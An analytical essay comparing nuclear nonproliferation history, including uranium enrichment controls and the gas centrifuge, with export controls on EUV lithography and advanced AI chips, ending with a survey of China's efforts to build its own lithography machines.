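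The claim about raw materials doesn't hold up well. The richest ore was concentrated in a few places in 1945, but the Soviet Union managed with poor ore from Saxony. Enriched uranium is scarce because few states have the plants to make it. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* estimated that about 110 states could make some of the non-nuclear components for nuclear facilities. Seventy-one states and Taiwan had more than a minimum amount of nuclear material, but only 14 states operated enrichment plants. The chip supply chain is similar in that it also narrows well after the raw materials are mined.

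| Stage | For a bomb | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material | Uranium ore, present in many countries | Quartz, present almost everywhere |
| Equipment for the hardest step | Enrichment plants, in 14 states | EUV machines, from one firm |
| Product of that step | Enriched uranium | AI chips, most of them from TSMC |

Chips are easier to deny than enriched uranium if the measure is the number of suppliers. The main disagreement with AI Frontiers, which expects the dominance of a few firms to end, is about how long a chokepoint like this can last.

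Chips are still an imperfect match for enriched uranium. A state needs only a modest amount of enriched uranium, once, to become a nuclear power, whereas an AI developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips and has to replace them as better ones appear. A single leak that would be disastrous in the nuclear case might therefore hardly matter in AI. But chips are harder for inspectors to detect because they aren't radioactive. Controlling enrichment plants also never blocked every route to a bomb, since a state could use plutonium instead.

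The comparison can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that many of their uses of the analogy don't require the two technologies to be alike, such as borrowing concepts like deterrence, looking for policies that failed, and citing the radical proposals of the 1940s to get a hearing for radical proposals now. In Hatz's view, finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also a lesson.

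But nobody can use the Soviet bomb of 1949 to work out the odds of a Chinese EUV machine by 2030. Hatz cites scholars who warn that history can't directly show what would otherwise have happened, and that one case is a poor basis for generalising. There are more cases to study in enrichment, because some twenty countries have developed centrifuges, but even that record is better evidence of how denial fails than of when it fails.

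### Who restricted equipment in 1946

Steury, a CIA historian, writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that after April 1946 comprehensive restrictions applied to all equipment that might conceivably help produce uranium. Steury attributes the restrictions to CoCom but cites no source for this.

The dates rule CoCom out. According to the US Department of Commerce's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a draft study written while the committee was operating, the United States and several European governments formed CoCom's parent body in October and November 1949, and CoCom first met in February 1950. Even the general American controls on exports to the Soviet bloc officially began only in December 1947, with a National Security Council decision.

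So if anyone did restrict equipment in April 1946, it was a national government acting under its own law. It was most likely the United States, which still had its wartime powers to license exports, perhaps acting with Britain. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act that summer. Acton says the act began a policy he calls "develop and deny", under which the United States refused to transfer nuclear technology to anyone until 1954. CoCom later continued this American policy with an international embargo list for atomic energy items.

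The early restrictions probably did little to delay the first Soviet bomb, which used plutonium and so didn't depend on enrichment. The Soviet Union could also get industrial supplies, as well as ore, from its zone of Germany. Steury describes a chemical plant at Bitterfeld that by January 1947 was sending the Soviets 30 tons a month of a highly purified metal for uranium processing. The United States made 3 to 5 tons of it a year. CIA analysts nevertheless assumed in March 1948 that the export controls were working and that shortages of laboratory equipment were holding Soviet atomic plants back.

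### The gas centrifuge

In the 1940s it was reasonable to think that enrichment would remain a chokepoint. People had in mind the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which used a process called gaseous diffusion. Few countries could have built a plant like that, and none could have hidden it. The Oak Ridge plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

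The Manhattan Project had also looked at the gas centrifuge. Groves and his advisers gave it up because the machines kept breaking down, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. After the war, the Soviet Union continued the work using German and Austrian prisoners, and developed a reliable machine that was far simpler than any in the United States or Germany. One prisoner, the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe, described it to American officials in Washington in early 1957, after his release. He reproduced the work at the University of Virginia from 1958 to 1960.

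The Soviet Union, then under embargo, had found the cheaper method, and the United States learned of it from a former prisoner. The centrifuge did not depend on secrets stolen from Oak Ridge, so it would have appeared even if American controls on diffusion technology had worked perfectly.

In 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission, concluded that building a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult. It estimated that a highly industrial country such as Sweden would need about 5 years, a partly industrial one such as Israel or Brazil about 6.5, and a non-industrial one such as Cuba or Egypt about 8, with help from a more advanced state. A Commission official thought that 20 to 30 countries besides the leaders had the necessary skills.

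In 1964 Union Carbide revised its estimates. It now thought that a highly industrial country would need 8 years on its own, but 5 with some knowledge of American work. A partly industrial country would need about 9 years on its own and about 7 with that knowledge. By these estimates, keeping the American results secret would delay a newcomer by roughly two or three years. That delay would be useful, but the calculation assumes that nobody else publishes.

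In 1960 West Germany and the Netherlands were publishing their centrifuge research openly because they wanted cheap fuel for power stations. The Commission's staff considered the West German programme the most extensive in the world, and Brazil had already bought several machines. The Commission proposed that the West German and Dutch governments classify their latest advances. A State Department adviser expected the West Germans to be reluctant, since sudden secrecy could make their neighbours suspect a weapons programme. Groves had faced a similar problem in 1943, when the Soviet Union ordered uranium.

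### Supplier rules and the Khan network

The exporting states first agreed on common rules in the 1970s. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. The European Leadership Network's *From nuclear stability to AI safety* describes the group as informal and draws a parallel with how governments might handle exports of AI technology.

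Governments controlled enrichment more tightly than most nuclear technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had pooled their centrifuge work in a consortium called Urenco, and they generally refused to sell the technology. They later made exceptions for the United States and France, but Acton explains that they supplied the machines as a "black box", so the operator never learned the classified details of the design. Similarly, TSMC could not build the ASML lithography machines that it operates very well.

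In the mid-1970s, before the guidelines were in place, the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole blueprints from Urenco's Dutch plant. Within a few years, according to the National Security Archive, Pakistan had bought equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses from a number of suppliers and set up a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. The United States and its allies made only half-hearted attempts to slow this down because they put the Cold War first. During the 1990s Khan passed the technology to Iran, North Korea and possibly India.

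Libya also bought from Khan's network but got much less out of it. It had money, designs and components, but evidently not an organisation that could turn them into a working plant. It eventually agreed to give up its weapons programmes. A photograph published with the Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* shows the surrendered centrifuge parts after they were shipped to Oak Ridge.

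### Are supply controls on enrichment obsolete?

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks that controls on enrichment technology are no longer effective. For *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold.

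Kemp found that Union Carbide's centrifuge team, which had no more than 15 people, overcame the main technical difficulties and had a group of linked machines running within 15 months. In a passage that Milan (2025) quotes at length in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. He put the cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million. The workforce had fallen from thousands to dozens in about two decades, though partly because Oak Ridge was a much larger plant.

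Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the article, says that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 13 out of 20 that succeeded without outside help. The two figures may rest on different criteria, but both come to roughly two-thirds. Kemp says the barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. By then, ordinary industry had improved nearly everywhere, while the requirements for a bomb had stayed the same since the 1940s.

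That reasoning only partly applies to chips. A centrifuge designed in the 1960s still makes weapon material as good as ever, but a chip factory designed ten years ago makes chips that are ten years behind its rivals'. China's industry is advancing, as everyone's did in Kemp's account, but so are the leading chipmakers. This is probably the best reason to expect chip denial to last longer than the denial of enrichment technology, and it would weaken if progress at the leading foundries slowed.

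Acton is more favourable to supply controls. He estimates that developing the technology to enrich uranium on a meaningful scale would cost at least a few hundred million dollars, more than ten times Kemp's figure. The two figures may not cover the same thing, since Kemp's $20 million is for a small plant and Acton's estimate is for the whole effort to develop the technology. But a government starting from nothing has to pay for the development as well, so Acton's figure seems the better guide to what it would spend. He also points out that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all used centrifuges based on illicitly acquired Urenco designs, and that Brazil and India may have done so too. This is not proof that these states would have struggled to develop a centrifuge at home, since a stolen design was available and saved time.

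Kemp doesn't want to abolish the controls either. He accepts that they hold back higher-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb. He also told MIT News' *3 Questions* that running a research and development programme remains hard, and that technical barriers can add to the difficulties of a state with weak institutions, naming Libya and possibly Iraq. Jenkins adds in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that controls force a state to spend time solving problems for itself.

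These concessions matter more for chips than for bombs. Limiting performance does little to stop a state from making a bomb, because it can still make one with poor centrifuges, but performance is most of what AI chip controls are meant to limit. The point about weak institutions, however, doesn't help the case for denying chips to China, which is very good at organising large engineering projects.

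### Why so few states have the bomb

If centrifuges are easy to build, many more states should have nuclear weapons. Knox and Squassoni (2021) recall that President Kennedy warned in 1963 of as many as 25 new nuclear-armed states within a decade, but the total today is nine. One could take this as proof that denying the technology worked.

A forecast made for Robert McNamara's Defense Department that same year suggests otherwise. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists the eight states that McNamara thought might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India, Israel and South Africa did build nuclear weapons, although South Africa later dismantled its own. The four that did not were rich industrial countries that were at least as capable by any technical measure.

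The difference between the two groups was mostly political. West Germany, Japan and Australia had security treaties with the United States, and none of the four countries that built weapons could rely on an American guarantee. Sweden, which Kemp credits with developing centrifuges independently, had no guarantee either but still gave up its weapons programme, so guarantees aren't the whole explanation. Kemp told MIT News that most states that could build a bomb haven't, and that many of them value their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a weapon.

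Jenkins gives more of the credit to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. He counts only nine states known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear activities after joining, and says that all but Iraq and Syria gave them up, by choice or under persuasion, well short of a weapon. His count is slightly too favorable to the treaty because he treats North Korea as a state outside it, though North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Still, the treaty's record is much better than people expected in the 1960s.

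The controls probably helped these political efforts by making a bomb slower and more expensive to build, which left more time for persuasion. But the small number of nuclear-armed states is weak evidence that denial alone can stop a determined government. Pakistan and North Korea were both determined to build a bomb, and did so despite the controls.

It is weaker still as evidence about China. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the treaty because each wanted fewer nuclear-armed states. In a study that Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Chip controls target a superpower and offer it nothing in return for staying behind. AI also has many ordinary uses, so a government would give up far more by promising to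 do without the best chips than by promising not to build a bomb.

### What could do the same to EUV

Export controls give a denied country a reason to look for substitutes, as AI Frontiers points out. The history of the centrifuge suggests watching for methods that make ASML's machines unnecessary, as well as China's attempts to copy them, which get most of the attention. Engineers are pursuing several such methods, some much further along than others, but at the end of 2026 none appears to be producing leading AI chips in volume without EUV.

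One possibility is a different light source. ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin. A particle accelerator could produce the same light, possibly with more power and at lower cost. The American start-up xLight is developing one, and the US Commerce Department agreed in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million in it. Its accelerator would feed light into lithography machines like ASML's, so it would improve EUV without removing the chokepoint. A country that built such a source would still need the mirrors, the masks and the rest of the machine.

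Another American start-up, Substrate, wants to replace the whole machine. In October 2025 it announced that it had used X-rays from an accelerator to print features as fine as those from ASML's most advanced equipment, and said it hoped to reach volume production in 2028. It had shown only test patterns, which are far from mass-produced working processors. IBM and others spent heavily on X-ray lithography in the 1980s and 1990s before giving up on it. That counts against Substrate, but the Manhattan Project also gave up on the centrifuge, and Zippe's work in Virginia showed about fifteen years later that it had done so too early.

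Nanoimprint machines press a patterned stamp into a soft coating on the wafer instead of projecting the pattern with light. The Japanese company Canon began selling such a machine in October 2023 and delivered one to a research consortium in Texas the following year. Canon claims the machine can print lines 14 nanometres wide, about what a foundry needs for chips a few years behind the best.

Nanoimprint presses a stamp onto the wafer, so a speck of dirt on the stamp spoils the same spot on one chip after another. The stamp also has to line up almost perfectly with the layers below, dozens of times. Makers of memory chips can tolerate some defects because they build in spare cells, so nanoimprint will probably be usable for memory before it is usable for AI processors. Canon's machines also come from Japan, which cooperates with the American controls. But the principle is public, and Chinese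 companies are developing their own machines.

Electron beams can already draw finer patterns than EUV, and manufacturers use them to make the masks for ordinary lithography. But they are slow, because a beam draws the pattern spot by spot. A standard wafer 300 millimetres across has room for about 700 trillion spots measuring 10 nanometres by 10. A beam that exposed a billion spots a second would take about eight days to cover one layer of one wafer. Matching ASML's EUV machines, which process more than 150 wafers an hour, would take about 30,000 such beams working in parallel. Mapper, a Dutch company, spent years developing a machine with thousands of beams and went bankrupt in 2018. ASML bought its intellectual property soon afterwards.

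The parallel with enrichment is weakest here. A government that wants a bomb can accept a slow and wasteful process, but patterning chips with electron beams would suit only a government that needed a few hundred excellent ones.

The most mature way to do without EUV machines is to use more chips of an older kind. A manufacturer can join or stack several processors in one package, then link many packages into a single system. Huawei has sold such a system since 2025, built from 384 of its own AI processors. If each older chip does a third as much work as a newer one for the same power, matching the newer chips takes three times as many chips and three times the electricity, which China can supply more easily than EUV machines.

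Unlike the centrifuge, this approach costs more than the method it replaces. It does not close the gap by itself, because Nvidia also joins processors together and starts with better ones. It also increases demand for other scarce parts, such as the high-bandwidth memory that every additional processor needs. The American controls cover this memory too, so it may limit China's use of this approach more than lithography does.

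## Why so few firms can make advanced AI chips

Companies keep looking for ways round EUV. How long ASML stays the only supplier depends on what makes its machines so hard to build.

### Inside an EUV machine

To make the light, a nozzle shoots around 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum chamber. Each droplet is about a third as wide as a human hair, and a carbon dioxide laser hits it twice in flight. The first pulse flattens the droplet into a disc, and a much stronger second pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost some of their electrons. The plasma gives off extreme ultraviolet light, which a curved mirror collects and sends into the rest of the machine.

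Making this light bright enough took many years. ASML's early production machines ran at a few tens of watts when factories needed about 250, a level ASML demonstrated only in 2017. In April 2025 it demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, which the *Strategic report* in its 2025 annual report credits to 25 years of engineering.

Air and glass both absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, but reflects at most about 70 per cent of the light. After ten reflections less than 3 per cent is left, which is the main reason the source has to be so bright.

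The patterned mask is also a mirror. It reflects light into more mirrors, which shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer. The wafer lies on a stage that moves in step with the mask, so that a narrow band of light sweeps across one rectangle of the wafer. The stage then shifts to the next of about a hundred rectangles. ASML's main model, the NXE:3800E, can process 220 wafers an hour, or one every 16 seconds, so it exposes about six rectangles a second. Each rectangle has to line up with the layer underneath to within about a nanometre. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, explains in the company's *Financial performance* that at this level of precision a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter a great deal.

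ASML buys about 80 per cent of its parts and materials from other firms, and several of the hardest parts have only one source. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT makes the mirrors, which it polishes so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the laser. ASML makes the tin source itself, having bought Cymer, the Californian firm that was developing it, in 2013. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, is less concentrated because several Japanese companies make it. Most of it comes from Japan, according to *Lithography War* (2026), by @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field.

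The market for these parts is tiny. A second maker of EUV mirrors would need years of polishing experience and its own measuring equipment to compete for orders of fifty or sixty sets a year. According to the website longform.social's reading of ASML's accounts, ASML considers second suppliers for EUV parts uneconomic and had lent Zeiss €1.9 billion by the end of 2025 to help pay for more capacity. A country that wants to copy the machine therefore also has to copy what Zeiss and Trumpf do, or find another way to do it.

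### The finest line a machine can print

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

resolution = k1 × wavelength / aperture

The aperture (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of the illumination and the chemistry of the photoresist. Engineers have lowered k1 for decades, but it cannot go below 0.25 for dense, evenly spaced lines printed in a single exposure. Chipmakers prefer to keep it at 0.3 or above.

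| Type of machine | Wavelength | Aperture | Finest line at k1 = 0.3 | Limit at k1 = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV without water | 193 nm | 0.93 | 62 nm | 52 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| EUV, "High-NA" | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm |

The aperture cannot exceed 1 in air. Immersion machines raise that limit with a film of water, which kept 193-nanometre light at the leading edge for more than a decade. EUV's wavelength is about 14 times shorter, but its mirrors have only a quarter of an immersion lens's aperture, so the finest line it can print is about 3.5 times narrower. The newest EUV machines, called High-NA, recover some of the lost aperture.

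Process names such as "5-nanometre" are now only labels, and nothing on the chip measures 5 nanometres. The tightest wiring in a chip of that class repeats about every 28 nanometres, so the lines and the gaps between them are each roughly 14 nanometres wide. A standard EUV machine can print this pattern in one exposure. Even at its theoretical limit, an immersion machine can only print lines that repeat every 71 nanometres or so, or less often, so it has to build the pattern from at least three sparser ones, and in practice usually four.

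The simplest method is to print every fourth line, etch it, coat the wafer again and print the next set in the gaps. Any misalignment between the passes makes some gaps too narrow and others too wide. Engineers can also deposit a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, which leaves two lines in place of one, or four if they repeat the process. The film needs no separate alignment, but it produces only regular stripes, which the factory must cut into a circuit with further exposures.

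Every additional pass also lowers the yield. If each pass spoiled 1 per cent of the chips, about 90 per cent would still work after ten layers printed in one pass each, but only about 67 per cent if each layer took four passes. Samirul Ariff Othman, an analyst whom Lee quotes, cites alignment errors and defects as reasons to expect lower yields from immersion DUV than from EUV.

### Who makes what

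The number of firms is very small at every advanced stage, though the evidence for the exact shares varies in quality.

| Stage | Suppliers | Recent output or share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | 48 sold in 2025 |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, with Nikon far behind | ASML sold 131 in 2025 |
| Leading-edge processors | TSMC, then Samsung and Intel | TSMC makes roughly 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025 |
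| Advanced packaging for AI chips | Mainly TSMC | About 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 |

The EUV figure is ASML's own, and the immersion figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The others are analysts' estimates. The 90 per cent figure for TSMC is especially rough because it depends on which chips count as leading-edge. ASML, which sells to all of these chipmakers, describes the same concentration in its accounts, with a single major company leading the foundry market and three major makers of DRAM, the type of memory chip used in high-bandwidth memory.

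Packaging is probably the least durable of these bottlenecks. By the same kind of estimate, TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity during 2025. The work is difficult, but the features are coarser and more companies can supply the equipment.

ASML's sales also show what it costs to do without EUV. The company took €24.5 billion from machines in 2025, and *ASML's Systems Sales Grow in Double Digits* (Roy, 2026) attributes 48 per cent of that to EUV and 42 per cent to immersion. The average price was therefore about €245 million for an EUV machine and a little under €80 million for an immersion machine. (heise online's *Lithography systems* gives €170 million to €200 million for a standard EUV machine, but that looks out of date, since the four High-NA machines ASML sold, at about €350 million each, account for only a small part of the difference.) An immersion machine can expose around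 300 wafers an hour, so if a layer needs four exposures, it finishes about 75. Three immersion machines, costing about €240 million in total, can do the work of one EUV machine on that layer.

Chipmakers spend about the same on lithography machines whether they use EUV or the older immersion method. The older method costs more overall because it needs more etching, coating and masks, and spoils more chips. A country that can still buy immersion machines can make more advanced chips without EUV than ASML's monopoly might suggest.

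### What a newcomer would have to learn

Making advanced chips takes experience as well as the right machines. Samsung and Intel have bought EUV machines from ASML, as TSMC has, but both struggled for years to match TSMC's yields. Much of what TSMC knows about running a process comes from printing millions of wafers and tracing each fault to its cause. Its engineers could not write all of this knowledge down, and some of it applies only to a particular factory.

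ASML has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer one of its own machines, the PAS 5500, which it introduced in the early 1990s. Nearly all of them are still in use, and ASML wants to keep them running until at least 2035, even as their electronics become obsolete and experienced engineers retire and take their knowledge with them. An outsider with an EUV machine and no drawings would face a much harder job. But ASML's experience also suggests that patient engineers with a working machine can recover much of the knowledge behind it.

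A company with many machines in use learns faster than one with few. According to @lithos_graphein, lithography machines produce a stream of data that even the chipmakers running them cannot see, and ASML uses it to improve its designs. Chinese factories have an estimated 350 of its immersion machines. A fault that occurs once per hundred machine-years would appear three or four times a year in a fleet of that size, but a newcomer with five machines might wait twenty years to see it.

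The same machines need constant servicing. ASML earned €8.2 billion from service and upgrades in 2025, a quarter of its sales, and €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). Its engineers can also raise the output of machines already in a factory, sometimes with little more than new software. A chipmaker that chose a newcomer's machine would give up this support as well as a proven product. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would use this dependence against Chinese factories. The Senate's version would stop servicing of their immersion machines.

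Customers also help to develop the machines. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23 per cent of ASML and agreed to put €1.38 billion into its research, much of it for EUV. Intel received the first High-NA machine, a new EUV model, in late 2023, and by the end of 2025 ASML's customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on High-NA machines. In July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using High-NA in production (ASML 2026). The new model therefore took about two and a half years to reach production, even though ASML already dominated the market and Intel wanted the machine to succeed. A newcomer would first have to find a chipmaker willing to commit wafers and staff time to a machine that might never work well.

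Few companies could hope to earn back the cost of developing extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. A rival with a quarter of the EUV market would have sold about 12 machines that year, for around €2.9 billion at ASML's average price. ASML's research also covers its other products, but the rival would also have to pay to build its machines. It would have very few buyers, since ASML's two largest customers account for 38 per cent of its sales.

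This last obstacle is weaker than it was. The AI boom is quickly enlarging the market, and ASML's gross margin reached 57.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which gives investors a reason to back start-ups such as Substrate. The obstacle also matters far less to a government than to a company. The Soviet Union, for example, mined the low-grade ore in Saxony even though it made no commercial sense.

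### The example of Nikon

The Japanese company Nikon also makes immersion machines, but advanced factories rarely use them. @lithos_graphein considers Nikon's machines as good as ASML's, and takes their rare use as proof that something other than technology keeps competitors out. Advanced factories have built their processes around ASML's machines, and @lithos_graphein sees control over the specification of those machines as the only real barrier. *Lithography War* concludes that China will not develop advanced lithography quickly, and that continuing to sell it some immersion machines would shut out Chinese toolmakers forever.

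The argument has some merit. A factory adjusts each layer of a chip to the small quirks of the machine that prints it, so switching to another manufacturer's machine means repeating months of work and probably losing some yield in the meantime. Nikon's plans fit this explanation. It has been developing an immersion machine, for release around 2028, that would be compatible with processes set up on ASML's machines. It would hardly need to do this if chipmakers chose machines on quality alone.

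But Nikon's lack of customers doesn't show that its machines are equally good. Factories would also avoid Nikon if its machines were slightly slower or less accurate, and a half-nanometre difference in alignment can decide a purchase. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

Nikon's history suggests that a lead in lithography need not last forever. Nikon and Canon led the market in the 1980s and 1990s. ASML, then a newcomer, overtook Nikon in the early 2000s, helped first by a machine with two wafer stages, which could measure one wafer while exposing another, and then by moving quickly to immersion lithography. Chipmakers had built their processes around Nikon's machines, but they switched when the technology was changing and they had to rework those processes anyway. An established supplier is therefore probably most vulnerable during such changes.

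The biggest difficulty is applying Nikon's example to China. Nikon has to win over customers who are free to buy from ASML, and a Chinese toolmaker may not have to. If export controls or government orders stop a Chinese foundry from buying ASML's machines, it will use a worse one, and its engineers will help to improve it. *Lithography War* accepts much of this, and opposes the MATCH Act for that reason. So although Nikon's experience is good evidence that a product as good as its rival's can fail in an open market, it is weak evidence about a protected one. China's toolmakers are still far behind, making about five lithography machines a year compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James 2026).

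### Why money works more slowly on chips

Uranium was scarce in 1945 because few people had looked for it and nobody had been willing to pay for poor ore. Both things changed once governments wanted bombs, and miners already knew how to extract the ore. The Saxon mines delivered their first uranium seven months after the Soviet search there began, and by 1950 they were producing more than 1,000 tons a year.

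Someone has to learn how to make EUV machines and then build each one, whereas new uranium deposits can be found. ASML introduced its current line of EUV machines in 2013 and shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, 17 years after its first working prototype. It took that long even though ASML could buy from any supplier in the world and had its customers' support.

Once that learning is complete, money can expand production, as the AI boom shows. In July 2026 ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines that year and planned to increase capacity by 30 per cent in 2027. It was looking into another 30 per cent increase for 2028, which would bring annual capacity to about 110 machines. By October ASML was saying that even this would not fully meet demand, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026).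 Some customers were already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030.

This demand comes from some of the richest companies in the world, and they still have to wait. ASML cannot expand faster than its suppliers. It is working closely with one of them, Zeiss, to raise output, according to a news report copied on SemiWiki. Once built, the machines need factories to house them and other equipment that can keep pace.

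Caution accounts for some of the delay. ASML warns its shareholders that it would struggle to cut costs in a downturn, and Nordqvist notes that customers can change their forecasts before the machines arrive. A government that promised to buy every machine could probably make capacity grow faster. Growth from 44 standard machines in 2025 to about 110 in 2028, a factor of two and a half in three years, would be slow only compared with the mines.

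So a government willing to pay any price should expect to wait longer for advanced chips than the Soviet Union waited for uranium. It could still get them, though, and it may not need the 17 years that ASML took. ASML spent much of that time finding out whether EUV could work at all and which light source to use. A country starting now knows that tin droplets and layered mirrors work, just as Soviet scientists knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. It can hire engineers who have worked on the machines. It may also steal designs, and ASML acknowledges that outsiders and its own employees have taken its intellectual property.

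A government can also settle for a much slower machine than any company would buy. Eleven machines that each exposed 20 wafers an hour would match the output of one of ASML's, provided that they printed as accurately and broke down no more often. Engineers learn how to make machines accurate and reliable mainly by running them in a factory. Money helps with that only indirectly, by paying for more machines to learn on and covering a foundry's losses while it uses machines that aren't ready.

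## China's effort to make its own lithography machines and AI chips

China has hired former ASML engineers, set up toolmakers with state money, and started to build lithography machines that are much worse than ASML's. News reports tend to call the results breakthroughs, whatever stage they have reached. A prototype shows that a machine can work, and a factory trial shows whether it can print good chips day after day, but China gets more AI chips only when the machine is used in volume production.

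| Project | Stage at the end of 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV machines from Shanghai Aishengna | First few machines, still in need of testing | About five planned for 2026 |
| EUV machine in Shenzhen | Prototype | Makes EUV light, but no working chips when reported in December 2025 |
| EUV light source from Langdao Silex | Prototype of one component | Rated at just over 15 watts |
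| SMIC's advanced chips, printed on imported immersion machines | Volume production | Phone chips and AI chips on sale |
| High-bandwidth memory from CXMT | Early volume production | Far less than Huawei needs |

### Immersion machines from Shanghai

In July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion DUV machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. The first were to go to the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong and to CXMT, China's largest memory maker. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group.

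Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its work. Corporate records show that it was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders and registered capital of seven billion yuan, about $1 billion. It has since absorbed teams from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's leading lithography firm, and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of a Huawei-backed toolmaker. Yuliangsheng had begun testing a prototype in 2025.

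Five machines a year is closer to an extended factory trial than to the mass production the reports describe. The person who named Aishengna told Reuters that its machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan similarly said that high-volume manufacturing depends on yield, alignment, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, none of which a handful of new machines can yet prove.

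A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would produce immersion machines at commercial scale in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treats the July news as a sign that the forecast was wrong. That seems premature, since five untested machines are not commercial-scale production. ASML, by comparison, sold 131 immersion machines in 2025.

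The machines also don't free China from foreign suppliers. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) calls them "mostly home-grown", which leaves open how much of each machine is foreign. Even a perfect Chinese machine would need photoresist, a coating that comes mostly from Japan. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of the photoresist for immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

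China has a history of announcing lithography machines that never reach a factory. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul. He recalls the excitement over a Chinese 193-nanometre machine a few years ago and says he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, such announcements keep coming because local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's attention and money, and good news helps them get both.

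The Aishengna story doesn't really fit that pattern, because the company announced nothing and the details came from anonymous sources. That makes the story somewhat more believable than a press release, but no easier to check.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which a team of former ASML engineers finished in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype fills nearly an entire factory floor. ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus, and after failing to match that size, the team made theirs many times larger to get more power. It produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more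 realistic.

The weakest part of the prototype is the optics. The team has struggled to get anything like Zeiss's mirrors, and although a research institute in Changchun managed to feed the light into the optical system, the optics still need a lot of work. This is to be expected, because an engineer who leaves ASML can bring a good understanding of the whole machine, but the knowledge of how to polish the mirrors is at Zeiss.

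China offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). Some of the engineers in Shenzhen work under false names. A separate team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart and reassembles components from EUV and DUV machines, while a camera over each desk records their work. Anyone who reassembles a component gets a bonus.

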